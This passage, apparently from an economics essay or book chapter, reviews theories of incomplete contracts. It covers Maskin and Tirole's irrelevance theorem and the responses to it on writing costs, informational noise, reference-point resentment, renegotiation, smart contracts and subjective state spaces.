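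Writing a complete contract is like ordering from every menu in advance. Maskin and Tirole's contract avoids part of that work because the parties choose physical actions only after they know the state. But Ergin and Sarver's diner has to think about her own tastes, and the theorem assumes that the parties learn theirs without effort.

### Rigid terms and discretion

Writing costs are different from thinking costs. Tirole calls them "ink costs" and "search costs", terms he borrows from Benjamin Klein. Someone may know exactly what should happen in every case and still find it too expensive to put into a contract. Ronald Dye modelled this in 1985 with a fixed cost for each contingency. Hart and Bengt Holmström objected that a well-chosen phrase can cover many contingencies cheaply, as "if it has rained" covers every state in which it has rained.

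Battigalli and Maggi (2002), in *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts*, start instead from the cost of describing circumstances and behaviour. A contract is *rigid* if its obligations depend too little on circumstances, and leaves *discretion* if it specifies too loosely what the parties must do. Suppose a homeowner hires a gardener and each clause costs 3 to write. If watering the lawn after rain wastes only 2 over the season, an exception for rain isn't worth writing, so the contract is rigid and requires watering every day. If the owner loses only 2 when the gardener trims the hedge in his own way, the contract omits the hedge and leaves him discretion over it.

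Battigalli and Maggi (2008), in *Costly contracting in a long-term relationship*, let the parties contract repeatedly. The owner could then hire the gardener afresh on each dry day and never write a clause about rain. He would pay for a new contract each time, so a single contract with an exception for rain may be cheaper if the job lasts long enough. Suzuki (2020), in *Efficiently Imprecise Contracts*, also studies writing costs, and uses predicate logic to model the natural language of contracts.

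A payoff-based message game seems to avoid these costs. The text of Maskin's game is the same length however many states there are, because the parties' announcements replace descriptions of the states. Even the gardener's contract could say "water the lawn when the owner asks". A theory of writing costs can therefore explain incomplete contracts among parties who share the same information and can commit not to renegotiate only if it excludes such games or assumes that they are expensive to draft and play. Assuming such expense is reasonable for a gardener's contract, but less so for one worth hundreds of millions, where drafting a game would cost little compared with the stakes.

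### Events that no finite text captures

A contract may also be impossible to write. Anderlini and Felli (1994), in *Incomplete written contracts*, note that courts usually enforce written terms. They model this by requiring a contract to be an algorithm, a finite list of instructions that takes the state as input and produces an outcome. If there are infinitely many states, some rules have no such algorithm, because there are more possible rules than finite texts.

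Anderlini and Felli prove that this requirement alone is not enough to make contracts incomplete. A finite text can do nearly as well as an infinite one if, for example, the best price depends on an endless list of details, each half as important as the one before. A contract that covers the first ten details then captures all but about a thousandth of what matters. Anderlini and Felli do get incomplete contracts when they also require the parties to choose their contract by an algorithm.

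Maskin's game easily satisfies the first requirement, since its price formula uses only addition and subtraction. Anderlini and Felli's contracts map states directly to outcomes, whereas a message game bases outcomes on what the parties say about the state. Their restriction on how parties choose is a bigger problem for the game, because people who cannot always compute which contract is best may not be able to compute their best move in a message game either.

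In *Unforeseen Contingencies*, Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli model events that a contract cannot describe even approximately well. The parties know an event's consequences and probabilities, but any description can list only finitely many of its features and leaves out others that matter. As an extreme example, suppose that one of two partners will end up with 64 and the other with 196, and that each is equally likely to be the unlucky one however many features of the state they specify. If utility is the square root of wealth, each expects a utility of (8 + 14)/2 = 11, the same as from having 121 for certain. They would like to agree to share the total equally, which would give them 130 each. But a clause that used weather, prices or any other list of features to determine who pays whom would be no better than a coin toss.

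Al-Najjar and colleagues show that no model with ordinary probabilities can deliver the result. It requires probabilities that do not add up over infinite lists of events. For example, every whole number could have a probability of zero while the whole numbers together have a probability of one. The set of states must also be small in a technical sense, and the one they use is discrete.

The parties in this model can compute expected payoffs without being able to describe events, and Maskin and Tirole say that this is harmless. If a court could see the partners' wealth, a contract could require the richer one to pay the other half the difference. If it could not, a message game might still identify the poorer one, because with this utility function people take fewer risks when they have less. So being unable to describe the event hurts the partners only if something else rules out contracts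 based on payoffs and announcements. The model explains how an event can be impossible to describe, but it does not refute the irrelevance theorem.

### Courts that void contracts

If the parties leave an event out of the contract, a court can deal with it later. Anderlini, Felli and Postlewaite, in *Courts of Law and Unforeseen Contingencies*, study a court that can either uphold a contract or void it, in which case the parties renegotiate. Voiding protects a risk-averse seller from a disastrous change in costs, but it also brings back the hold-up problem. The best rule is to void the contract only when an unforeseen event creates a large enough risk.

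American courts already do something similar. They may excuse a party when an unexpected event makes performance extremely burdensome or destroys the purpose of the deal. In one case, a court let the government cancel a timber contract after a fire on adjacent land, because the parties had not considered that the forest might lose its capacity to regenerate. The court asked whether they had actually considered this, not whether they should have.

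Anderlini and colleagues set Maskin and Tirole's mechanism aside because it needs a court with wide discretion and forms of communication well beyond anything seen in practice. This is a judgement about institutions, not a proof that the mechanism would fail. They acknowledge that in their simple model, where the court and both parties want the same thing, the parties could try to achieve the same result privately. The case for an active court is stronger when the parties have different information.

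## The case that the mechanisms ask too much of shared knowledge and goodwill

Maskin and Tirole's message games assume that both parties know exactly what the good is worth once it exists, and that a party who does badly in the game will still carry out the contract properly. Someone can reject either assumption and still accept that people forecast their payoffs well.

### Parties who are almost sure

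*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) examines a game of the type Moore and Repullo proposed in 1988, which works much like Maskin's. A good costs nothing to produce and is worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer, and the parties want him to pay what it is worth. He announces "high" and pays 14, or announces "low" and pays 10 unless the seller challenges him. If she does, he pays a fine of 9 and may then buy the good for 6. If he buys, she receives the fine as well as the price. If he refuses, she pays 9 and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

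| Course of the game | Buyer's payoff if the good is worth 14 | Buyer's payoff if it is worth 10 | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" | 0 | −4 | 14 |
| "Low", no challenge | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer buys | −1 | −5 | 15 |
| "Low", challenge, buyer refuses | −2 | −4 | −2 or −4 |

When both parties know the value, this works because only a buyer who has lied will buy at 6 after a challenge, which is also why Maskin's game works.

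Now suppose that neither the buyer nor the seller sees the value directly. Each gets a private signal that is almost always right. The signals differ about 1% of the time, and when they do, the buyer's is almost certainly correct. When both knew the value, a seller whose good was worth 14 would have known that a buyer who announced "low" was lying. But if the buyer always reported his signal truthfully, a seller who had seen a high signal and heard "low" would now conclude that her own signal was wrong. She would not challenge him, because she would expect a payoff of −4 if she did. A buyer with a high signal could then announce "low" and pay 10 for a good worth nearly 14, so truthful reporting is not an equilibrium.

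The parties cannot get close to truthful play either, in which the buyer almost never lies and the seller almost always challenges him when her signal contradicts his report. If she challenged that reliably, he would never lie, so she would believe him despite her signal and stop challenging.

If the errors follow a different pattern, so that the low signal is probably right when the signals differ, the game also has an equilibrium in which the buyer always announces "low" and the seller never challenges. If she did challenge, he would conclude that she had seen a low signal and that the good was worth only 10, so he would refuse it at 6. Her challenge would fail, so she accepts 10 even when both have seen high signals. His belief is odd, since by challenging she claims that the good is worth more. But nobody challenges in this equilibrium, so he never sees evidence against the belief, and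 Aghion and colleagues show that the equilibrium survives a standard test for implausible beliefs.

Their general theorem covers every game played in stages, when the rule for choosing outcomes is not *Maskin monotonic*. A rule is Maskin monotonic if, whenever it selects an outcome in one state, it also selects that outcome in any other state where nobody likes it less compared with the alternatives. A price that follows the buyer's valuation breaks this condition. When the good is worth 10 to the buyer, the rule requires trade at 10. When it is worth 14, the buyer likes trading at 10 even more and the seller likes it just as much, but the rule requires a price of 14.

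The theorem is that if a game with finitely many moves implements such a rule when everyone knows the state, arbitrarily small errors in the parties' signals can also give the game an equilibrium with the wrong outcome. This is because the original game always has a bad equilibrium that depends on an empty threat, such as the buyer's threat to refuse the good at 6. Subgame perfection rules out that equilibrium when everyone knows the state. With noise, a surprising move can change what a party believes about the good, so that carrying out the threat becomes his best choice.

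This is serious for contracts meant to solve the hold-up problem. Maskin's game rewards research by setting a price of 40 for a good worth 100 and 90 for a good worth 150, which violates the condition. But the theorem does not imply that the parties will play the bad equilibrium or that no good one remains.

Aghion and colleagues also use imperfect information to defend the theory of ownership. Suppose, ignoring production costs, that only the buyer learns whether a good is worth 100 or 150 to him, and that the seller could get 100 for it elsewhere. If she owns it, she can ask him for 149 and sell it elsewhere if he refuses. She then gains 49 if her research raises the value from 100 to 150. If the good were useless after a refusal, the parties would want him to have it at either value. He could then always claim that it was worth 100, so she would gain nothing from research. A contract could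 keep him honest by sometimes withholding the good, but that would waste it. Ownership therefore has a purpose even among rational parties. However, the seller in this example knows nothing about the value, which is a much larger departure from shared knowledge than a 1% error.

### How much noise a game can tolerate

One reply is to aim for almost the right outcome. Suppose the contract cancels the trade 1% of the time, whatever the buyer announces. A buyer who values the good at 10 would rather pay 10 for a 99% chance of getting it than 10.11 to get it for certain, while a buyer who values it at 14 would prefer certainty. This difference makes the rule Maskin monotonic, so the parties can implement it without relying on subgame perfection. But they must leave a valuable good untraded 1% of the time, and when that happens they would both want to renegotiate. In Maskin and Tirole's games,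 by contrast, the wasteful outcomes never occur in equilibrium.

Eccles and Wegner (2016), in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, object instead to the kind of noise. They assume that people know their own preferences and are slightly unsure only about other people's. Any game in which one party moves and the other responds then still works despite small errors. In their example, a firm offers a worker a high or a low wage, and he accepts or refuses. If he knows what his alternatives are worth, the firm almost always offers the right wage. If he is unsure and the firm knows more, there is also an equilibrium in which every worker gets the high wage, because a worker would take a low offer as a sign that his alternatives were good and refuse it.

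The contract in which the seller presents a design and the buyer accepts or refuses it at 110 has this two-stage form. Maskin's game has three stages (announcement, challenge and choice), and Eccles and Wegner find that longer games often fail even under their assumption. But the failure may be mild. Suppose the buyer in the game above knows the value, 14 and 10 are equally likely, and the seller's signal is wrong 1% of the time. The bad equilibrium disappears, because a buyer who knows that the good is worth 14 will always buy it at 6. In one equilibrium, the buyer lies about 3% of the time when the good is worth 14, and the seller challenges about 81% of the time when her signal contradicts him. He lies less often as her signal improves, so the price is nearly always right.

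The damage therefore depends mainly on whether the buyer can learn about his own valuation from the seller. He probably can if she has just redesigned a component he has never used, but probably not if he has already tested it in his factory. Economists have since designed games that tolerate more noise and tried them in the laboratory.

### Contracts that set expectations

Hart mentions the problem of noise only in passing. His main objection is that people resent outcomes they think are unfair. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, distinguish *perfunctory* performance, which a court can enforce, from *consummate* performance, which it cannot. A court can tell whether a wedding caterer provided food, but not whether she took care over the cake. She gives up little or nothing by performing well, so she does it if she feels well treated. If not, she *shades*, keeping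 to the letter of the contract but doing less than she could. The buyer can shade too, for example by paying late or refusing to discuss her concerns.

In the basic model, people feel entitled to the best outcome that the contract permits, and they shade by a fraction θ of any shortfall. Suppose a good is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing to make. If they leave the price until later, the buyer feels entitled to pay 0 and the seller feels entitled to receive 100. At a price of 50, each is 50 short, so shading reduces their combined payoff by 100θ. A higher price would reduce the seller's shortfall but increase the buyer's by the same amount, so the total loss would not change. If they fix the price when they sign, neither has anything to resent. Hart and Moore assume that competition at signing makes the price seem fair, since no other seller gets more and no other seller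 would accept less.

A fixed price has its own cost when values and costs are uncertain. In one of their examples, there are three possible states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | 9 | 20 | 20 |
| Seller's cost | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Trade at a fixed price of 9? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trade at a fixed price of 10? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trade if the buyer may choose 9 or 10? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with a loss of θ |

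In state 3, the buyer chooses a price of 9 and the seller thinks he should have chosen 10. A message game that set the price at 10 only in state 2 would not prevent this disagreement, because in state 3 she would still want him to play as if it were state 2 and would resent his refusal. Hart and Moore assume that every outcome the game permits affects what people feel entitled to, including outcomes that never occur in equilibrium. Maskin and Tirole's games need such outcomes to deter lying.

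This reduces the value of message games but does not necessarily eliminate it. In the running example of Maskin's game, suppose for simplicity that the parties compare only its two prices, 40 and 90, and that θ is one fifth. If the seller does the research, the buyer pays 90, feels overcharged by 50, and shades by 10 at her expense. Her return from research falls from 50 to 40, which still covers its cost of 30. Total welfare is 90, compared with 80 under a fixed price, which would not reward research. The game stops being useful only when θ reaches two fifths. Hart and Moore avoid this comparison because their model has no investments that a court cannot verify. The model explains why parties choose simple contracts when they have no such investment to encourage, but is less convincing when they do.

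### Testing for resentment

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2008) tested the theory in the laboratory, in a paper also called *Contracts as Reference Points*. In Hart's simplified account, students played buyers and sellers, and each buyer met two sellers. The good was worth 20 to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or, less often, 16. The buyer chose either a rigid contract with a fixed price or a flexible one that let him set the price later, up to a limit of 16. The sellers then competed in an auction. The price, or the lowest permitted price in a flexible contract, started at 10 and rose until one of them accepted, usually very soon. After both sides had seen the cost, they traded if the contract allowed it. The seller could then pay a small amount to impose a large loss on the buyer.

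Fully rational sellers would never pay to hurt the buyer, so he would choose the flexible contract, paying 10 when the cost was 10 and 16 when it was 16. The theory instead predicts a trade-off. If the high cost has a 20% chance, the buyer earns an average of 8 from the rigid contract and 8.8 − 4.8θ from the flexible one, so he should prefer the rigid contract when θ is above one sixth.

The results broadly fit the theory. Buyers often chose rigid contracts, which were also more profitable. Under flexible contracts, buyers offered more than 10 when the cost was low, and sellers still shaded significantly. Sellers rarely shaded under rigid contracts, even though these gave the buyer nearly all the gains. Fehr and colleagues conclude that prior competition makes the terms seem legitimate, and that people mainly resent outcomes within the contract.

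Later experiments support this only in part. Hart reports that when he, Fehr and Zehnder let buyers explain in advance how they would set the price, flexible contracts worked better but the trade-off remained. Jordi Brandts, Matthew Ellman and Gary Charness let people communicate freely in a somewhat different setting, and flexible contracts did better than rigid ones. Björn Bartling and Klaus Schmidt found some evidence that people regard a contract's terms as fair even without competition, which casts doubt on the role Hart and Moore give to competition.

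The result on free communication matters most for message games. Hart and Moore admit that the seller in their three-state example would have less reason to feel cheated if the buyer said at signing that he would pay 10 only if her cost required it. They reply that people interpret values and costs in their own favour, but the experiment with free communication suggests that talking can largely solve this problem. Also, the original experiment compared a fixed price with a price chosen by the buyer, so it did not test whether people resent missing out on outcomes that a message game permits but never reaches.

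### Why parties leave out events they could name

Many contracts omit events that the parties could easily foresee, describe and prove. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) point out in *More is Less* that few contracts had a pandemic clause in 2020, and they know of no rush to add one since. Many contracts also do not specify what happens if a party breaches them. Indescribability cannot explain these gaps, and the cost of writing a few more lines seems too small to do so. The 2008 model cannot explain them either. In that model, people feel entitled to the best permitted outcome in each state, so a clause about one state does not affect what they expect in another.

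In the new model, a clause can set a precedent for events that it does not cover. Suppose that a couple and their caterer both think an equal split of any gains is fair, and that the couple may need a marquee. They could agree a price of 21 for it if it rains, but they might also need it for a reason that they could not prove to a court. These figures are illustrative:

| | Light rain | Heavy rain | Unprovable reason |
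|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the couple | 22 | 32 | 60 |
| Caterer's cost | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Gains from trade | 12 | 12 | 30 |

Without a rain clause, they would agree on 45 in the unprovable case. With one, the caterer can base her claim on light rain, when she would have made a profit of 11. The gains are 18 larger, so she adds half of that, 9, and asks for 50. The couple can base their offer on heavy rain, when she would have made only 1, and offer 40. They are 10 apart, and shading costs them 10θ. No other price in the rain clause would bring them closer. The clause gains them nothing when it rains, because they would have agreed on an equal split anyway.

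The clause does harm here because "rain" covers two different cases. If it covered only one, the parties could choose a price that split the gains equally in that case, without setting an awkward precedent for another. The clause would also be worth including if each side thought it deserved nearly all the gains, because they would argue just as much in the unprovable case without it. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart therefore expect contracts to become less complete as parties get to know and like each other. They contrast this with theories in which people leave out clauses to avoid revealing private information, a motive that matters most at the start of a relationship.

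In *Hart on Incomplete Contracts*, Klein (2013) calls an earlier version of this paper Hart's most explicit recent attempt to explain why contracts are incomplete. But the paper concedes much of Maskin and Tirole's argument, because the parties could have described the events that the missing clauses would have covered.

### Whether resentment explains too much

An economist can object that these models assume the resentment their results depend on. Hart and Moore do not derive people's feelings of entitlement from anything more basic. They call their behavioural assumptions strong, and say that no single experiment or model supports exactly what they do. They also suggest that shading can stand for other costs, such as haggling. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart then change the assumption about what people feel entitled to in order to explain missing clauses. If economists can add a new assumption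 for each new puzzle, the theory becomes hard to refute. Hart acknowledges that, in general, there is one way to model rationality and perhaps infinitely many ways to model irrationality.

Other assumptions can produce similar results. Fabian Herweg and Klaus Schmidt assume that people compare a renegotiated deal with the original contract and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Some renegotiations that would benefit both sides financially then fail, even though nobody feels cheated or shades. Hart has proposed the kind of weaker assumption about rationality that Maskin and Tirole asked for, but the experiments do not show that resentment is why firms avoid message games.

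## Whether parties can bind themselves not to renegotiate

Even parties who know each other's payoffs exactly and bear no grudges will want to cancel a punishment that hurts them both. In the earlier example of Maskin's game, a buyer who understates the value of the improved good pays the seller 100 when she challenges him. He then chooses whether to buy the good at 125. If he refuses, the challenge fails and she owes a fine of 200, which has to go to an outsider because paying it to the buyer would give him a reason to refuse.

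When the fine falls due, each party would lose 100 under the contract, since he has paid 100 and she has received 100 but owes 200. If they cancel the contract, they save the 200 and can still trade the good for gains of 130. Splitting the total of 330 equally gives each of them 165, so each ends up with a net gain of 65.

| What happens to the fine of 200 | Lying buyer's payoff if he buys at 125 | Lying buyer's payoff if he refuses |
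|---|---|---|
| The outsider receives it | −75 | −100 |
| The buyer receives it | −75 | 100 |
| The parties cancel it and trade | −75 | 65 |

Telling the truth would have earned him 60, so if the parties can cancel the fine, he does better by lying and then making her valid challenge fail.

### Ruling out a second deal

Maskin and Tirole argue that the standard models never explain why rational parties cannot make their contract irrevocable, as people do with irrevocable trusts. The usual answer is that a court acts only when one party sues, and nobody sues if both want to cancel the contract. Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties could register the contract publicly and play the game in front of an arbitrator. Labour negotiations already use similar arrangements.

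The parties might instead leave the first contract in place and sign a second one that undoes it. A single enforcement authority could refuse to recognise the second contract. If there are several authorities, the first contract can include a clause that voids any second contract and lets whoever produces evidence of one collect a large penalty from the other party. Suppose the penalty is 500. The secret deal described above gains each party 165, but either of them could then report it and collect 500. Each expects the other to do so, so neither signs. With such a clause, the parties may not need an arbitrator either, provided a court can check afterwards what each of them did in the game.

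Hart pointed out to Maskin and Tirole that the parties could get around this clause by using a middleman. If they want to trade more than their contract allows, the seller can sell to the middleman, who then sells to the buyer. Each sale is a first contract between its parties, so a ban on second contracts does not cover it. Maskin and Tirole answer that the contract could also ban later dealings with third parties. A general ban would block legitimate business, but the contract could limit the ban to cases where someone has already departed from equilibrium play, so the parties would never expect it to apply.

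These devices make secret deals risky, but they work less well between firms that trade with each other regularly. A supplier who collects 500 by informing on a customer may lose orders worth far more. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that renegotiation is important and widespread in practice, but they object that economists have no theory of why fully rational parties could not prevent it.

### What courts will enforce

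All of these clauses work only if a court will hold the parties to their first agreement after both have changed their minds. American judges have long been reluctant to do this. In *Beatty v Guggenheim* (1919), an employment contract allowed changes only in writing, but the employer had agreed orally to let an employee keep a stake in some mining claims. Judge Benjamin Cardozo accepted the oral consent because "no limitation self-imposed can destroy their power to contract again". Holden and Malani report in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (2019) that American courts do not enforce clauses that forbid all future modification, although the legal scholar Christine Jolls has proposed that they should.

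English law now appears stricter, but the difference matters little here. Rock Advertising rented offices in London from MWB and fell more than £12,000 behind on its payments. It claimed that an MWB employee had agreed by phone to a new payment schedule, but the contract required any variation to be in writing and signed. In *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited*, Sumption (2018) held for a majority of the UK Supreme Court that the oral variation was invalid. He reasoned that once people have made a contract, they are free to change it only as far as the contract allows.

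The case concerned only the form that a change must take, although that principle, read broadly, might support a complete ban on renegotiation. Lord Briggs, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, observed that nobody doubts the parties could remove such a clause by a signed written variation. He thought it conceptually impossible for them to give up their freedom to change the contract by unanimous agreement. In the example, the buyer and seller have 330 to share if they cancel the fine and trade, so having to sign a written variation would not stop them.

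Courts also dislike penalty clauses, which make a party pay more than the loss it has caused. This is a separate problem for Maskin and Tirole, because the fines in the message game and the reward for informing both look like penalties. According to Holden and Malani, courts may be more permissive when both parties are sophisticated businesses.

A 1902 case shows a practical reason for the courts' attitude. A company hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 each for the season, plus two cents per salmon, and took them to its cannery in Alaska. Once there, they refused to fish unless the company raised the $50 to $100. A trial court upheld the new terms, but an appeal court struck them down. Holden and Malani describe later research that found evidence both that the fishermen were exploiting the company and that they had reason to think its nets inadequate. A ban on all modification would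 have prevented hold-up, but also a fair adjustment if conditions really had changed. Parties lose nothing from such a ban if their contract already leads to the right outcome in every state, as Maskin and Tirole assume, but those who might have overlooked something have more reason to keep their freedom to renegotiate.

### Fines that a computer collects

Holden and Malani propose replacing the court with a smart contract on a blockchain. A *blockchain* is a public record of transactions, kept jointly by many computers, that is practically impossible to alter. A *smart contract* is a program that carries out transactions on it automatically. The parties could put money under the control of such a program and have it pay any fine to strangers. In their design, the program sends the money to randomly generated accounts and publishes the passwords, so the first person to use them can take it.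 Holden and Malani compare this to announcing that there is a pile of cash on a Manhattan street corner.

A court could not reverse the payment. It might order the other party to compensate the one who was fined, but the program can allow for this. If the intended fine is 200 and a court would award compensation of 50, the program takes 250.

Maskin's game seems well suited to this design, because a fine depends only on announcements, challenges and choices that the parties could enter into the program themselves. A ban on second deals is harder to automate. Holden and Malani suggest giving the program access to the parties' messages and bank accounts, but it would have no record of a conversation between their employees. The program might fine the parties for trading again at a lower price, but it would then also fine them for an innocent price cut after costs had fallen.

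If the buyer refuses to buy at 125, the program can destroy the 200, but it cannot stop him and the seller from trading the good privately afterward. They can also bargain before he chooses, for example over a payment for making her challenge succeed. The offers and fines would have to allow for both possibilities. The parties also need enough assets to cover the fines, and a mistake can be expensive. If a company accidentally emails a draft of its final offer, the program cannot let it withdraw the offer, because a company could then make a second offer by calling its first one an error.

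Holden and Malani disclose that they were both consulting for a blockchain startup when they wrote the paper. Their main illustration, a contract between Apple and the glassmaker Corning, is hypothetical, so it shows how firms might commit themselves but is not evidence that any have.

### A gamble instead of a fine

Maskin and Tirole also have an argument that does not depend on the parties committing not to renegotiate. Renegotiation undermines the fine because it is hard to punish one party without either rewarding the other or wasting money that both would like to keep. A gamble can punish a party who dislikes risk without doing either.

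Suppose that the seller's utility from an amount of money y is −exp(−y/100) and that the buyer cares only about his average payoff. If her challenge fails, a fair coin decides whether she pays him g or he pays her g. For her, this is as bad as losing 200 for certain if

½ exp(g/100) + ½ exp(−g/100) = exp(2)

which gives g ≈ 269. The buyer gains nothing on average, so he has no reason to make a valid challenge fail. There is also no outsider whose money the parties could keep.

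The method still works if the buyer is equally risk-averse. She could face equal odds of paying him 266 or receiving 66 from him. He would be indifferent to this gamble, but for her it would still be as bad as losing 200.

The seller also has to change the offer she makes when she challenges him. If the buyer refuses to buy, the two of them will bargain and trade anyway. He can expect 65 from this if the good is worth 150 to him and 40 if it is worth 100. A price of 125 would therefore no longer expose a lie, but a price of 75 would. A buyer who values the good at 150 gains 75 by accepting, which is more than 65. One who values it at 100 would gain only 25, so he would refuse and bargain. A liar who faces this challenge buys and ends up 25 down after his fine of 100, when the truth would have earned him 60. (The rule for judging challenges has to allow for the later bargaining too.)

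### Whether the parties would cancel the gamble

The parties will not both agree to cancel the gamble after the coin has landed, because one of them would lose by cancelling. Maskin suggests that the buyer report his choice on a computer that draws the result the instant he presses the key for a failed challenge. The parties could still renegotiate before he chooses.

If the seller has challenged a truthful buyer, both expect the challenge to fail and would like to drop the gamble. Dropping it is worth 200 to her, so under an equal split she pays him 100 and escapes half the punishment. The contract can make up for this with a larger gamble. A gamble of plus or minus 469 is as bad for her as losing 400, so she would pay him 200 to drop it. This works as long as he can demand a definite share of what she saves.

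If she has caught a real lie, they expect the challenge to succeed and the gamble never to take place, so they gain nothing by dropping the gamble. She would also refuse to replace it with a fixed payment to him, because that would give him a reason to make her challenge fail.

Hart suggested that a party might buy insurance against the gamble from someone who doesn't mind risk. Maskin and Tirole reply that the parties could keep secret the details of the randomising device, such as a computer program. An insurer who could not check the odds would worry that the customer knew they were unfavourable to the insurer. This seems reasonable, but it requires that the parties can convince each other that the device is fair without being able to convince anyone else.

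### Theorem 3

Maskin and Tirole's general result for parties who cannot rule out renegotiation, Theorem 3, has these conditions:

- Each party's utility depends on the money value of the action to that party plus any payment, and both parties are at least slightly risk-averse.
- Payments between them can be any size.
- The parties can describe at least one action that is always feasible, such as no trade.
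- The contract is Pareto-optimal and *renegotiation welfare-neutral*.

The last condition is that the contract requires the same payments in any two states where, after renumbering the actions, renegotiation would lead to the same payments from every starting point. If all these conditions hold, there is a message game that achieves the contract's outcome in subgame-perfect equilibrium, even though the parties cannot describe the states and will renegotiate anything wasteful.

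The condition on the contract is easy to meet in the running example. If the parties start from no trade and split the gains equally, they agree on a price of half the sum of value and cost. Two states can count as the same under renegotiation only if this sum is the same in both. Maskin's price is value plus cost minus 80, so it is also the same in both. Maskin and Tirole argue that typical models in the literature, including Segal's, satisfy the condition too. Segal, and Hart and Moore, found contracts nearly worthless only because they assumed risk-neutral parties.

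"Slightly risk-averse" covers a wide range, though, and the size of the gamble varies with it. If the 100 in the seller's utility function is replaced by a larger number, she minds risk less:

| Number in the utility function | Gamble as bad as losing 200 for certain |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±269 |
| 10,000 | ±2,007 |
| 1,000,000 | about ±20,000 |

A company that hardly minds risk would therefore have to stake about 20,000 on a coin toss to support the sale of a good worth 150. Maskin and Tirole conjecture that small penalties would be enough, even with very little risk aversion, but do not prove it. Given the proof they do provide, the theorem is more persuasive for a small supplier than for a large company, provided the supplier can afford to lose the gamble.

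### When renegotiation makes descriptions matter

Under Theorem 3, neither renegotiation nor indescribability makes the parties worse off. Theorem 4 is weaker, but it does not require risk aversion. If the parties could carry out a contract despite renegotiation when they can describe the states, Theorem 4 gives conditions under which they could still carry it out when they cannot. The contract must again be Pareto-optimal and renegotiation welfare-neutral, and it must not give either party the most extreme efficient outcome. The set of possible states must also be *maximal*, which roughly means that any list of physical actions could have any of the payoff patterns possible for a list of that length. Maskin and Tirole admit that maximality and welfare-neutrality together are quite restrictive.

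Theorem 2 showed that welfare-neutrality is harmless under two conditions: the parties have no need for insurance, and there is no evidence about past effort. By Theorem 5, if both conditions hold for the payoffs after renegotiation, they also hold for the original payoffs. The reverse is not true, so descriptions are more likely to matter when the parties can renegotiate.

In Maskin and Tirole's example, there are two states and the same two efficient actions are available in each. These are the payoffs, with the first party's listed first:

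| | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Action 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Each state also has a wasteful third action. If the parties can describe the actions, they can agree to always take action 1. If the states are equally likely, the first party expects 0.5 and the second expects 1. If the parties can't describe the actions, a contract can refer only to "the action that the first party prefers" or "the action that the second party prefers". A coin toss between those two gives the first party the same 0.5 but the second only 0.75.

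If the parties can commit not to renegotiate, the wasteful actions solve this problem. The payoffs from these actions differ between the states, so a message game that includes them can reveal which state has occurred. If the parties will renegotiate, they replace a wasteful action with an efficient one in either state. The two states then differ only in that the second party's payoffs are twice as large in one of them, and no message game can reveal a difference of scale.

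### Changing how the parties bargain

Some economists allow renegotiation and use the contract to shape it. In 1994, Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Patrick Rey proposed that the contract give one party the right to a default trade and the other the right to make a single final offer. Suppose, in the version of the example where research lowers the seller's production cost from 70 to 20, that she may insist on selling the good at 100. She gets 100 minus her cost whatever the buyer offers, so she keeps the whole saving of 50. He gets everything else, so he also keeps the full return on any investment that makes the good more valuable to him.

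Holden and Malani point out that this arrangement also needs commitment. If she rejects his final offer while they could both still gain from a different deal, he will want to make another one.

Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt avoided this difficulty in 1995 with an option contract. The seller receives a fixed sum whether or not she delivers the good, and can choose to deliver it for another 70. Either party can send the other a signed offer of a new price, and the recipient decides whether to show it to the court. If the seller's cost turned out to be above 70, the buyer would offer to raise the price just enough to cover it. He would therefore get all the gains from renegotiation, even though further offers aren't banned. The seller earns 50 by delivering at a cost of 20 and breaks even at a cost of 70, so research earns her the full 50.

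Neither contract works when there are thousands of possible goods, or when research only makes the good more valuable to the buyer. Evans's model of bargaining with no final round covers both cases. One party sets the terms of trade, and the other has an option to accept them that never expires. Bargaining can then end in several ways, and the parties invest efficiently because each expects a bad outcome if it has invested too little. But real parties might not hold these expectations, and if they expected an equal split however much each had invested, they would face the hold-up problem again.

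### Evidence that could decide the question

An experiment could test how much renegotiation matters by having two groups play the same message game. One group would have to pay the fine for a failed challenge, and the other could agree to cancel it. If lying became common only in the second group, the option to renegotiate would be the cause.

To find out why firms don't use these games, economists would have to study contracts in which the parties can commit not to renegotiate. If firms began to write message games once courts enforced large penalties or programs could collect fines automatically, that would suggest renegotiation had been the obstacle. If firms still used fixed prices for purchases that require research by the supplier, something else would have to explain it, perhaps how well people forecast their payoffs or how they play such games.

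## Whether payoffs can be forecast when events cannot

Maskin states the irrelevance theorem for parties who can "assign a probability distribution to their possible future payoffs". The owner of Hart's power plant might well expect to lose money to the mine if he builds next door. But he could be wrong about how much he would lose and how likely the loss is, and the mine's owner could have a different estimate. Having some expectation of payoffs, having the correct distribution and sharing that distribution with the other party are separate assumptions, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

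### What a wish for flexibility reveals

The best support for payoff foresight comes from studying how much people want to keep their options open. Suppose a diner chooses a menu today but will not order for several months. If she were sure she would want fish, adding steak to the menu would be worth nothing to her. If she prefers a menu with both to a menu with either one alone, she acts as if she is unsure of her future tastes, even if she can't say what might change them.

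David Kreps showed in 1979 that people whose choices among menus meet some fairly weak conditions act as if they valued a menu x by the formula

V(x) = Σₛ max over b in x of U(b, s)

where b is a dish, s is a possible future taste and U(b, s) is how much the diner would like the dish if she had that taste. For each taste, she finds the best dish on the menu, and then she adds up the results. Economists call these tastes *subjective states*, because they infer them from her choices instead of listing events in the world. Kreps later suggested that they could stand in for events that a person cannot foresee.

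Kreps's formula does not settle which tastes she has in mind. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, consider someone who simply prefers longer menus. Two quite different sets of tastes explain her choices equally well:

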